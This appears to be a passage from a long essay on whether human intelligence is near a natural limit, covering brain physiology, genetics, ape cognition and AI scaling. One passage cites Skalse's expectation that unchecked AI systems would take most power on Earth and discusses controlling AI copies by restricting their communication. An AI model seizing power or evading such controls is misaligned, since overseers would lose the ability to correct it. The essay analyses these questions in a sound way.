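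Packing smaller neurons more tightly would shorten the distances signals travel, but the neurons would be noisier. Neurons generate signals by opening protein pores called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A thin axon has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* gives 0.08 to 0.1 micrometers as the smallest diameter at which an axon can work reliably, while the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometers. The average axon in a mouse's cortex is only about 0.3 micrometers in diameter. Adding channels would reduce the noise, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows only as the square root of the number of channels, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many channels and four times the energy.

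Two models combine several of these constraints to estimate the best size for a brain like ours. In Hofman's model, capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times our present volume, and our capacity is about two-thirds of that peak. In a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, our performance is 20 to 30% below the best possible, which a brain twice as large would reach. Both models suggest that a bigger brain of the same design would improve on ours by at most about half before further growth made it worse.

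These percentages don't translate into intelligence. Hofman's is based on the volume left for the parts of the brain beneath the cortex, which is an odd measure of thinking ability. The models also assume a fixed brain design, although primates got past an earlier limit by changing theirs. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. Most primate neurons stay small, so a human brain with that many weighs only 1.4 kilograms. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects each further increase in the resources devoted to the brain to bring a smaller benefit.

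### Getting through the birth canal

The most familiar explanation for why human brains stopped evolving to be larger is that babies' heads could not get any bigger and still fit through the birth canal. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking upright favored a compact pelvis while larger brains required a wide one, a conflict known as the obstetrical dilemma.

Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues reexamined the comparison behind this idea in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (2026). Earlier researchers had measured every primate's pelvis using measurements suited to humans, which made other species' births look easier than they are. With measurements suited to each species, humans still have the tightest fit of any living ape, but bushbabies and squirrel monkeys have tighter ones. A squirrel monkey's head at birth is larger than the opening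 it must pass through, and in one captive colony 16% of infants were stillborn. Very dangerous births can evidently persist despite natural selection, and a tight fit is not evidence that a species has reached the highest intelligence it can sustain.

There is good evidence that pelvic width involves trade-offs. *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025) analyzed 31,115 body scans and found that people with wider birth canals walked more slowly and had more hip arthritis but less back pain. Those with narrower canals had a higher risk of obstructed labor but a lower risk of disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the pelvic organs. It also found that genes for wider birth canals tend to go with genes for wider heads, so the two have evolved together, which has partly eased the conflict between head size and birth canal width.

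*Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed two well-preserved Neanderthal pelves. The regions that matter for childbirth were much like those of modern women, while those that matter for movement differed. The paper suggests that the main constraint for several hundred thousand years has been the need to support the pelvic floor, rather than the demands of walking.

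Either way, the birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head rather than an adult's brain. Human brains already grow a lot after birth, and Hofman thinks they could become larger without a radical change in development before or around birth. Longer childhoods also have disadvantages, but these don't come from the size of the pelvis.

### When can we improve on evolution?

The drawbacks of greater intelligence explain why evolution might have stopped, but they don't show that it stopped at the best point, or at a point that is best for us. Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a test for such cases in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe updated it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). Under this test, anyone who proposes to enhance the human body or mind should explain why we have not already evolved to be that way. If there is no good explanation,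 the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback. Three kinds of explanation pass the test.

The conditions that limited human intelligence may have changed. A brain running on 15 watts uses about 310 kilocalories a day. Doubling that could have been fatal to a forager in a bad season, but today it would require only a small extra meal. Surgeons can now deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal. We also have less need to watch for predators than our ancestors did and more need to do abstract work, such as reading spreadsheets, so a shift toward abstract thought could now be worth some loss in our sense of smell.

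Our goals may also differ from what natural selection favors, which is leaving more descendants. Many people value contraception, even though it reduces the number of children they have. Someone might also accept a mental change that made him a better mathematician but led him to have fewer children. Even if human intelligence were perfectly adjusted for reproduction, it might not be best for science or happiness.

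The last possibility is that evolution could not produce the better design. Some materials, such as those in silicon chips, are out of its reach. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change is harmful even though a large one would help. The human appendix may be an example. A smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so evolution can't get rid of it by gradually shrinking it.

Or there may not have been enough time. Suppose a mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by 0.1%. The ratio of people with it to people without it then grows by a factor of about 1.001 each generation. To go from one carrier in 10,000 to half the population takes

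ln(9,999) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 9,200 generations,

or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. That is nearly the whole history of our species. A population could therefore be far from its optimum and still be improving, as the minimum claim supposes.

All three explanations apply to intelligence, so we have no reason to presume that the human level is optimal today. But an enhancement can pass the test and still be unsafe. Bostrom and colleagues are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

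### How much unused room is in our genes?

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that breeders or genetic engineers could raise human intelligence a great deal using genetic variants people already carry. They could not do this if evolution had reached a hard limit. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he estimates that roughly 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability, though his data were too noisy to do much more than suggest an upper bound.

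Imagine that there are exactly 10,000 places in the genome where people differ, that the better version always adds the same small amount, and that half of all copies are the better version. Each person has two copies at each place, or 20,000 in all. The average person has 10,000 good ones, and the standard deviation is √(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 71. The best possible genome has 20,000 good copies, which is 10,000 above the average, so it lies

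10,000 ÷ 71 ≈ 141 standard deviations above the mean.

Hsu's rougher calculation gives about 100 standard deviations above average. He suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann may have been at about six, which in this model takes only 424 more good copies than average. The chance of getting all 20,000 at random is about one in 10⁶⁰²⁰, so it is unsurprising that nobody has.

The answer depends heavily on how common the better versions already are.

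| Share of copies that are already the better version | Distance of the best genome above the mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | 141 standard deviations |
| 90% | 47 standard deviations |
| 99% | 14 standard deviations |

Hsu thinks most of the harmful versions are fairly rare, as they would be if selection had been removing them. Harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed make up a person's mutational load. If the harmful versions are rare, a figure of about 47 standard deviations fits his view better than 141, and even 14 would be far beyond anyone who has lived.

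Breeding experiments show that selection can change a trait greatly. Researchers have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, and the two strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. But a hen that lays every day depends on a farmer to feed and protect it. These cases show that populations have variation for selection to act on, but they don't show that the same changes would have helped the plants or animals in the wild.

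The bigger weakness is the assumption that genetic effects add up. Hsu has good reasons to think they nearly do among living people. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yield well by adding up small effects. He also explains that interactions between genes would be hard to see when the variants involved are rare, because few people have the combinations that would reveal them.

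That explanation is also a reason not to extrapolate. Nearly everyone lies within six standard deviations of the mean, and the best genome in the first example is at 141, so our evidence covers about 4% of the distance. A slight curve that hardly matters within that range could dominate beyond it. Let *x* be a person's score if effects simply added up, in standard deviations, and suppose that actual ability is

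*y* = *x* − *x*²/40.

Someone at *x* = 2 would have an ability of 1.9, and the curvature would account for only about 0.1% of the variation among people. Yet ability would peak at 10, when *x* = 20, and each further "good" variant would reduce it. Hsu believes that some possible genomes are as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. That would put them about 12 standard deviations above average, which even this slight curvature would rule out.

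Larger genetic studies support the part of Hsu's argument that concerns ordinary variation. In a 2022 study of about three million people, Okbay and colleagues linked nearly 4,000 genetic variants to years of schooling, each with a tiny effect. They also tested whether two copies of a variant have twice the effect of one, and found no variant that clearly departed from this pattern. But years of schooling is a rough proxy for intelligence, and some of the apparent genetic effect comes from the families people grow up in. Studies of existing people, however large, also can't show what a genome unlike any of theirs would do.

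Human genetic variation could probably produce intelligence above the present human range, but we can't reliably estimate how far above. This unused variation doesn't refute the sweet-spot claim, because variants that raise test scores might have reduced survival or fertility through their other effects.

### Which of these costs would a machine pay?

Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the human level is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but an accident of slow neurons and narrow birth canals. In Muehlhauser's view, machines could exceed our limits because they can send signals about four million times faster than axons, carry out long chains of steps quickly, and fill a building instead of a skull. Muehlhauser also expected designers to build machines around near-optimal rules of reasoning, and machines to be able to inspect and edit their own thinking. These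 two expectations fit today's leading systems less well, since those are trained neural networks that pick up many human errors and that even their makers only partly understand.

Machines are still limited by energy. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares a brain's 12 watts with the 21 million watts used by Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper was written. Frontier's power could run 1.75 million brains. The paper concludes that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilization can supply. But this depends on how much computation superintelligence requires, and the paper notes that it may be a mistake to express what a brain does in computer operations. Ordinary chips already run systems that prove new theorems without simulating a brain. High energy use would limit how many such machines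 people could run and how fast, but there is no reason it would limit their ability to the human level.

Moving information takes a lot of energy and space in machines too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Wiring can also fill up to 90% of a chip's volume, compared with 40 to 60% of a brain's, partly because chips have only a few flat layers. Delay is much less of a problem for machines. A signal traveling at 75 meters per second takes two milliseconds to cross 15 centimeters of brain. Light travels 600 kilometers in that time, so a computer could be spread over several cities with no more delay between its parts than there is between the two sides of a brain.

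Noise affects transistors as well as ion channels. When a transistor's features shrink below about ten nanometers, one stray atom can change how it behaves. But engineers can switch materials or redesign the whole chip, whereas evolution has to modify existing animals.

The trade-offs in attention would apply to any mind that has to choose between persisting and trying something else, but a machine can make them less severe. In the puzzle model, cutting the switching time from 5 seconds to 0.5 nearly triples the best possible earnings per second. A machine could also run several copies of itself and give each a different approach. It could store a perfect record of every face separately from whatever it uses to recognize people, so it need not share Shereshevskii's difficulty.

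Most of the known drawbacks therefore either disappear in a machine or take effect at a different point. A simple model shows why the optimum for brains is a poor guide to the optimum for machines. Suppose that the benefits of *x* units of thinking capacity total *b* ln *x* and the drawbacks total *cx*. The best amount is *x* = *b*/*c*, because beyond that another unit's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If the drawbacks per unit are a hundredth as large for machines, the best amount for them is 100 times as large, even though the benefits have the same diminishing returns.

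The sweet-spot claim would matter more for AI if evolution had stopped at human intelligence because more brought no further benefit, rather than because its drawbacks were too great. That could have been true for foragers, who may have had little use for advanced mathematics, but it doesn't seem to be true now. Hsu describes a long-term study of children who scored in the top 1% on tests at age 13. Those who scored at the level of one in 10,000 later earned more doctorates and patents than those who barely made the top 1%. The benefits of intelligence therefore do not appear to run out just below the top of the human range. How far they continue beyond that range depends on the task.

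## Did humans take a single step that cannot be taken again?

Arguments that AI could far surpass human intelligence often start by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, but only humans have built computers and sent probes into space. A fairly small biological change therefore seems to have brought an enormous gain in ability, and another change might do the same.

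In *How Smart Are Humans?*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse explains the gap differently. He supposes that people are somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, and also have an inborn capacity for complex language that every other species lacks. Language lets people build on what earlier generations learned, which might explain most of what we have achieved. A species can acquire language only once, so AI might become a good deal more intelligent than people without leaving us as far behind as we have left chimpanzees. Skalse sums this up as "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", and calls the argument free speculation.

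Evidence from apes and children can help us judge how much of the gap came from language, but not whether a better way of sharing knowledge would bring another gain of similar size, because that depends on how machines learn.

### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) attributes human success more to "collective brains", groups of people who learn from one another over generations, than to innate intelligence. He gives the example of Burke and Wills, who led an expedition across Australia in 1860 and became trapped at Cooper's Creek on the way back. They couldn't hunt or fish for themselves, so they depended on fish from the local people and on nardoo, a fern that the locals made into flour. They had watched the locals prepare it but seem to have left out steps that made it safe, and both men died.

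People often don't understand the techniques they inherit. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Henrich describes a study of bow-making among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza understood some of the mechanics, but not why the compression of the wood matters, and they couldn't say what would happen with other materials because they had never tried any.

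Henrich also explains why so few species accumulate culture. Extra brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal can use it either to solve problems alone or to learn from others. Learning from others helps only if they know something useful, which they won't until their ancestors have been learning from each other for some time. Henrich thinks our ancestors overcame this obstacle because they had free hands, lived in large groups for protection from predators, and faced a climate that changed slowly enough for their parents' knowledge to remain useful but too fast for them to adapt genetically.

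A simple model shows how much copying matters. Suppose each generation retains a share *s* of what the previous one knew and discovers one new unit of knowledge. The total levels off when *K* = *sK* + 1, so

*K* = 1/(1 − *s*).

A species that retains half of its knowledge ends up with two units, one that retains 90% ends up with ten, and one that retains 99% ends up with a hundred. Two species could therefore be equally good at making discoveries and still differ greatly in how much they know. The model gives no reason to think that the benefit of better copying ran out with human speech. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the total by ten, while going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by only five.

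Some writers go further than Henrich. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies this account to AI, describes the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and people as "small to none" and attributes our advantage to an instinct for imitation. A comment titled *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* makes the milder claim that other animals learn much as we do, perhaps with less capacity, and that the decisive change was in how much knowledge people could accumulate.

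The case of the stranded explorers shows that a few intelligent adults can't quickly replace knowledge that took generations to build up, but it doesn't establish either claim. The local children learned to prepare nardoo, whereas an ape raised in the same camp would presumably have learned little of it. Culture can explain the human lead only in combination with the ability to absorb culture, and that ability may itself be much of what we mean by intelligence.

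### Toddlers and apes

One way to separate innate ability from culture is to test children who have absorbed little of it. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care center in Africa and Indonesia. Some tasks were physical and involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places. Others were social and involved learning by watching, communicating, and working out what someone else saw or intended.

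The children should have led by similar amounts on both kinds of task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans had evolved mainly to learn from others.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
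| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The overall scores fit the second prediction well, but they depend heavily on individual tasks. The social score averages three scales, one of which consists only of the copying task, with three trials. That task accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees in the social score. If the score averaged only the other two scales, the gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. This fits the idea that imitation is what sets us apart, but three trials are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

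The tie on physical tasks also depends on a single task, using a stick, which each participant tried once and the chimpanzees did much better on. Without it, the children would have led by about five points. The children did better on all three of the other causal tasks, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

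The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. A toddler who matches an older chimpanzee on physical tasks might grow up to be far better at them even without schooling. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an adult human is an ape with language added.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies of this kind, including Herrmann's, compare groups that differ in more than species. Unlike most of the apes, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. The groups also differed in age, recruitment, and where and how they were tested. In an earlier experiment on following a pointing finger, two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. In another, children pointed at toys less than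 two meters away, while apes had to ask for food from six meters and always moved closer first. When Leavens and colleagues placed food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, roughly half of the chimpanzees signaled without moving closer, as the children had.

Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. Their apes approached new objects and people more readily than the children did, so fear of the experimenters is an unlikely explanation for the apes' low social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* (2011) found that 14 orphaned apes did as well on social tasks as 14 raised by their mothers, although the orphans did worse on physical ones. Losing a mother doesn't seem to explain the low social scores either. But neither group grew up as a child does, so the comparison doesn't answer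 the main objection. The 2026 review *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* warns against treating results from deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

The reverse experiment, depriving a child of language, would be monstrous, and we can learn little from the few accidental cases. Genie, an American girl, spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. According to Skalse, researchers guessed that she was born with average intelligence but estimated that at 14 she had a mental age between five and eight. She had also suffered severe abuse and had little stimulation, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the lack of language. In other cases, the children may have had disabilities from birth, and stories of children raised by wolves are poorly documented. Skalse's argument doesn't depend on these cases, because language could be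 a huge advantage to a species even if it didn't help one person solve a puzzle alone.

### A larger primate brain

If language required a new kind of brain, we might expect ours to be built differently from those of other primates. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) checked this by counting cells. Her method turns brain tissue into a uniform soup, so a count from a small sample gives the total. Using data from other primates, she calculated that a primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms should contain 93 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, only about 7% fewer.

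Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that humans and other primates have the same proportion of neurons in the prefrontal region, which handles planning and abstract thought. Humans stand out for the total number in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. We have 16 billion neurons there, compared with nine billion in gorillas and orangutans and six to seven billion in chimpanzees.

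These counts don't show how the neurons are connected, so they can't rule out a special circuit for language. But they make the increase in neurons look ordinary. Herculano-Houzel estimates that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Yet gorillas don't outdo baboons by nearly as much as we outdo gorillas. She suggests that the benefit of extra neurons may grow faster than their number, or that a brain may cross a threshold.

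Which of these is right matters for AI. If the benefit of adding neurons grows as their number grows, enlarging artificial networks may bring similar gains again. If the extra neurons mattered mainly because they made language possible, the next threefold increase might help much less.

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) defend the continuous view against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one special ability. They argue that humans can store more information and pass it between mental processes faster. If so, other animals should partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, species should differ on simple tests of learning and memory, and small differences in capacity should sometimes produce large differences in behavior.

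There is good evidence that teaching apes language partly works. Apes can learn hundreds of words or symbols, and chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" get better at comparing one relationship with another. But the bonobo Kanzi, who understood many spoken sentences, still produced shorter utterances than a two-year-old child. So a lack of teaching is probably not the only obstacle.

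Species also differ on simple learning tests. In one, the subject must pick the odd one out of three objects. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees took 2,208, and children aged three to five took 203. The nonhuman animals have no language, so the differences among them must have another cause. But the children learned about 11 times as fast as the chimpanzees, which learned only about 1.6 times as fast as the monkeys. The larger gap could be a steep part of a continuous scale or could reflect the children's knowledge of words such as "different".

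The evidence is too weak to support Skalse's suggestion that chimpanzees have much better short-term memory than people, which would count against a general human advantage. In a well-known test, numerals flash on a screen and the subject has to touch their positions in order. After a year of practice, chimpanzees performed within the human range with five numerals but scored 65% with six, compared with 80% for people.

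The prediction about small differences is the most important one here because it explains how a gradual change could look like a single step. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that an animal must hold at least four items in memory to recognize ABAB as a repeating pattern. An animal that can hold only three will never recognize it, however long it studies. Differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. Raising the success rate of each stage in a ten-stage task from 50% to 90% raises the success rate of the whole task from about 0.1% to 35%.

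That jump can happen again. Someone who gets each stage right 90% of the time will almost never complete a task with 100 stages, but someone who gets each stage right 99% of the time will complete it 37% of the time. If our lead over chimpanzees arose in this way, further gradual improvement could make tasks possible that are as far beyond us as ten-stage tasks are beyond them.

### Was language the last step?

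Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues that evolution can't produce anything much more intelligent than people. In this account, clever animals are good at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small, and small groups can't support the division of labor that advanced thought requires. Language removed this limit. The biologist John Maynard Smith counted it among the eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside sex and complex cells. But Miles claims that once shared culture held large groups together, natural selection had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stopped rising. By the same reasoning, intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100.

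The last step of this argument is doubtful. Natural selection acts on any inherited difference that affects how many children people have, whether or not they live in a culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, describe the opposite effect, in which a growing store of useful knowledge favored people whose brains could absorb more of it. They credit this process with the 56 billion neurons our ancestors gained over about two million years. In any case, Miles's limit applies only to natural evolution, and his argument gives no reason why engineers could not go further. His worry about AI is that it might lack compassion.

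The physicist David Deutsch proposes a different kind of limit in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained at all. The idea resembles universality in computing. A simple calculator can do only what its designers built in, but a general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so no other computer can do a kind of calculation that it can't. If minds work the same way, people crossed the decisive threshold long ago, and an AI could have no idea that we couldn't in principle understand.

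Even if Deutsch is right, his claim doesn't cover how fast a mind works or how many resources it needs. A computer that does a thousand operations a second can run the same programs as one that does a trillion, but it needs about 32 years to do what the faster machine does in one second. Deutsch accepts that minds differ in speed and memory and expects people to make up the difference with technology. People already do this on a small scale. Few of us can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" by ear, but most can work it out on paper.

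In the discussion of Skalse's essay, one commenter accepts that language may make a mind "cognitively complete" but imagines a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors. At that speed, a 40-year career would take about 35 hours. *Why do people think humans are stupid* adds that an AI could be expert in every field at once and combine results that no single specialist knows. Being able to understand all of such a system's discoveries eventually would be little help to someone who had to compete with it.

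Language may not have been the last step for people. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) links human achievement to large communities of knowledge that depend especially on written language. Humans spoke for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote, and writing then let people learn from others they had never met, including the dead. If writing, printing and computer networks each made sharing knowledge much more effective, the kind of gain that language brought has happened again, although none of them changed our brains.

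### What machines can share

A commenter replies to Skalse that if our advantage came from sharing knowledge, machines could have a larger one. The commenter points out how hard it is to train a student to the level of an exceptional teacher. Engineers can copy a trained AI system in full, including skills nobody knows how to put into words. The copy is ready as soon as it has a computer to run on, whereas a human expert may need 20 years of education.

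Copies can also learn separately and pool the results. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day, engineers could train the next version on 27 years of experience, though much of it might be repetitive. The commenter also imagines merging two minds directly, which would avoid the misunderstandings that come with language, but merging minds is harder than copying them.

Research on human groups suggests another limit. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that innovation depends on how large, connected and diverse a population is, but that too much connection can slow it by spreading a mediocre solution before anyone develops a better one. Their example is electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but nearly vanished after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908. They also cite a study of US patents from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname patented more when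 they lived in more diverse counties.

A lack of diversity could severely limit identical copies of one AI. If 100 independent researchers each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If 100 copies all try the same approach, the chance stays at 1%. AI systems choose partly at random, so the chance for real copies would fall somewhere in between. Engineers could also add diversity by training different systems or keeping some groups apart for a while.

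AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, passed centuries of human experience within days because it could generate as many games as it needed. Most of the world can't be simulated so easily, and *Limits to Learning* argues that any mind must learn about it through slow trial and error. This limits the benefit of faster thinking. If a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project only about ten times faster. Running many experiments at once would help, unless each depended on the result of the last.

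Skalse accepts that AI would benefit from speed and from being able to copy itself and return to an earlier saved state. Skalse also expects unchecked AI systems to end up with most of the power on Earth. But if that power came from many copies of moderately intelligent systems, people would have more ways to control it. They could get useful work out of separate copies without letting them communicate freely, and could check each copy before it joined a group. Another commenter answers that a group of AIs that is collectively far smarter than any human group would be about as hard to oversee as a single superintelligence. That seems right once the group is working together, but Skalse's point is that people could decide whether to let it form.

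Skalse also distinguishes growth that is limited by resources from runaway self-improvement. Suppose an AI's ability is the efficiency of its methods multiplied by its computing power. An AI that redesigns itself without getting more hardware can improve only the efficiency. Its ability can grow at most fourfold if its methods start out a quarter as efficient as the best possible, or a millionfold if they start out a millionth as efficient. Any further growth needs more chips, memory or data, whose supply people might be able to control.

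For some problems, better methods may not help much. Skalse gives the example of programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. If such a program had to try every combination of *n* true-or-false variables, it would need up to 2^*n* attempts, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables. Engineers have found many shortcuts, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some formulas will always take impractically long. Skalse suggests that human brains may likewise be close to the best possible for most thinking tasks.

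We don't know whether today's AI methods are close to the best possible, but they seem to have plenty of room to improve. Genewein and colleagues credit better algorithms with tripling effective compute each year, which could not go on for long if the methods were already within a factor of four of the best. A commenter gives the example of ReLU, a very simple function that artificial neurons can use to turn inputs into outputs. A paper explained its advantages in 2000, but researchers largely ignored ReLU until about 2010, and by 2015 it was standard. Skalse replies that even the best possible AI would miss things that look obvious in hindsight, because no mind can search everything. Still, an AI that could read the neglected literature and test its ideas would probably find more such cases.

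### Telling a step from a slope

Pass-or-fail results don't reliably distinguish a single step from a continuous scale, since both can produce a sudden jump. Learning speed is more informative. Researchers could raise young apes among people and compare how quickly they and children of the same age learn under the same procedures. If these apes learned to copy almost as quickly as the children, experience would explain much of the social gap that Herrmann and colleagues found. If they remained ten times slower at both copying and learning arbitrary rules, a general difference in capacity would be more likely. Very few apes have grown up this way, and repeating the experiment on a large scale would raise serious ethical problems.

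AI makes some cleaner experiments possible, because developers can train networks of different sizes on the same human writing and test them on problems whose solutions the writing doesn't contain. If people owe their lead mainly to accumulated knowledge, the gains from added size should shrink quickly once a network is large enough to absorb that knowledge. If capacity itself matters, performance on new problems should keep improving as networks get larger.

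Researchers could also give three groups of AI systems the same difficult project. The systems in the first group would work alone, those in the second would exchange written messages, and those in the third would regularly be retrained on everything their group had learned. If the retrained group did only slightly better than the group that exchanged messages, language would already provide most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, as the one-step claim implies. If the retrained group did much better, that would suggest that another step is available.

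Skalse's view is consistent with today's AI systems proving new theorems, since human geniuses prove them too. Stronger evidence against both Skalse's view and Deutsch's would be AI systems regularly producing working inventions that experts could not understand even after years of patient explanation.

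## Is the gap between an ordinary person and a genius large or small?

People differ far less from one another than from chimpanzees, yet some struggle with fractions while others discover new physics. If only a small change separates an ordinary mind from a brilliant one, engineers who build an AI as intelligent as an ordinary person may soon build one as intelligent as a genius.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a small gap in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a line of intelligence that starts with mice and chimpanzees and continues far beyond Einstein. His reason is that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may have had a few genetic "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart. In his view, we picture them at opposite ends of the line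 because we deal only with other people in everyday life.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, explains why human brains should be so alike. Suppose an organ needs ten genes to work and half the population carries each one. Only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would then have all ten. A gene that is useful only alongside the other nine gives almost no advantage until the others are common, so complicated machinery can evolve only if nearly every member of the species comes to have each part. Robins may therefore differ in how smooth their feathers are while sharing complicated parts such as wings.

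If a genius's brain takes hardly more work to design than an idiot's, AI should pass both levels at almost the same time. In Scott Alexander's illustration on Slate Star Codex, AI might reach an average person's level on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's on January 2. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other. The gap may be wider than he thought, or it may be just as narrow but hard for engineers to cross.

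### Design and performance

A list of brain parts can't show that the gap is small. When the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same argument would imply that the gap between Einstein and a mouse is small. Another commenter, Anna Salamon, distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Chimpanzees are much farther from people than people are from each other in design effort, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. It is less obvious whether the same is true of accomplishment, especially if we compare differences rather than ratios.

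Yudkowsky replied that accomplishments can exaggerate the gap. A scale counting how many times someone had invented general relativity would put Einstein at one and nearly everyone else at zero. Accomplishments also depend on circumstances, since a clone of Einstein locked in an asylum would have achieved little.

He also imagined a virus that killed enough intelligent people to shift the whole distribution of intelligence down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. That seems right, but their physics might advance much more slowly. In a normal distribution, people at least three standard deviations above the old average would become about 43 times rarer, going from one in 741 to about one in 31,600.

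In *The range of human intelligence*, published by the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace measures the gap by performance and concludes that, on tasks people care about, the human range is large relative to the range below it. She cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These researchers and students were already good enough to enter their fields, so performance probably varies even more across the whole population.

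If a mediocre researcher produces one unit of work and the best produces ten, nine units separate them, while only one separates the mediocre researcher from someone who produces nothing. By this measure, most of the range lies between the mediocre and the excellent. But this conclusion depends on measuring the gaps as differences. If we use ratios instead, the range below the mediocre researcher is unlimited, because output can always be halved again.

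Grace allows that such large gaps may not be common, and that training or personality may account for much of the difference. People differ less in simpler abilities. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of every thousand and found that the higher measurement was usually only two or three times the lower. Similarly, Grace notes that the fastest runners cover 100 meters about twice as fast as mediocre ones.

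Small advantages compound over the stages of a research project. A scientist who is a third better than another at each of eight stages will produce (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10 times as much, which is the gap that Shockley found. An AI that became a third better at every stage would also increase its output about tenfold, so a wide range of output doesn't necessarily take long to cross.

### Broken machines

Even if the brains of geniuses and ordinary people are nearly identical, it may be hard to build a better brain. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some can reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than the slowest of them. Since the slow cars are so similar to the fast ones, you might expect yours to be racing soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

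But a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could mend in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Your car lacks that design work, and Grace compares the work ahead of you to two centuries of engineering. She makes the same point with dead people, whose brains can closely resemble living ones. AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, but that didn't mean it was about to pass living people.

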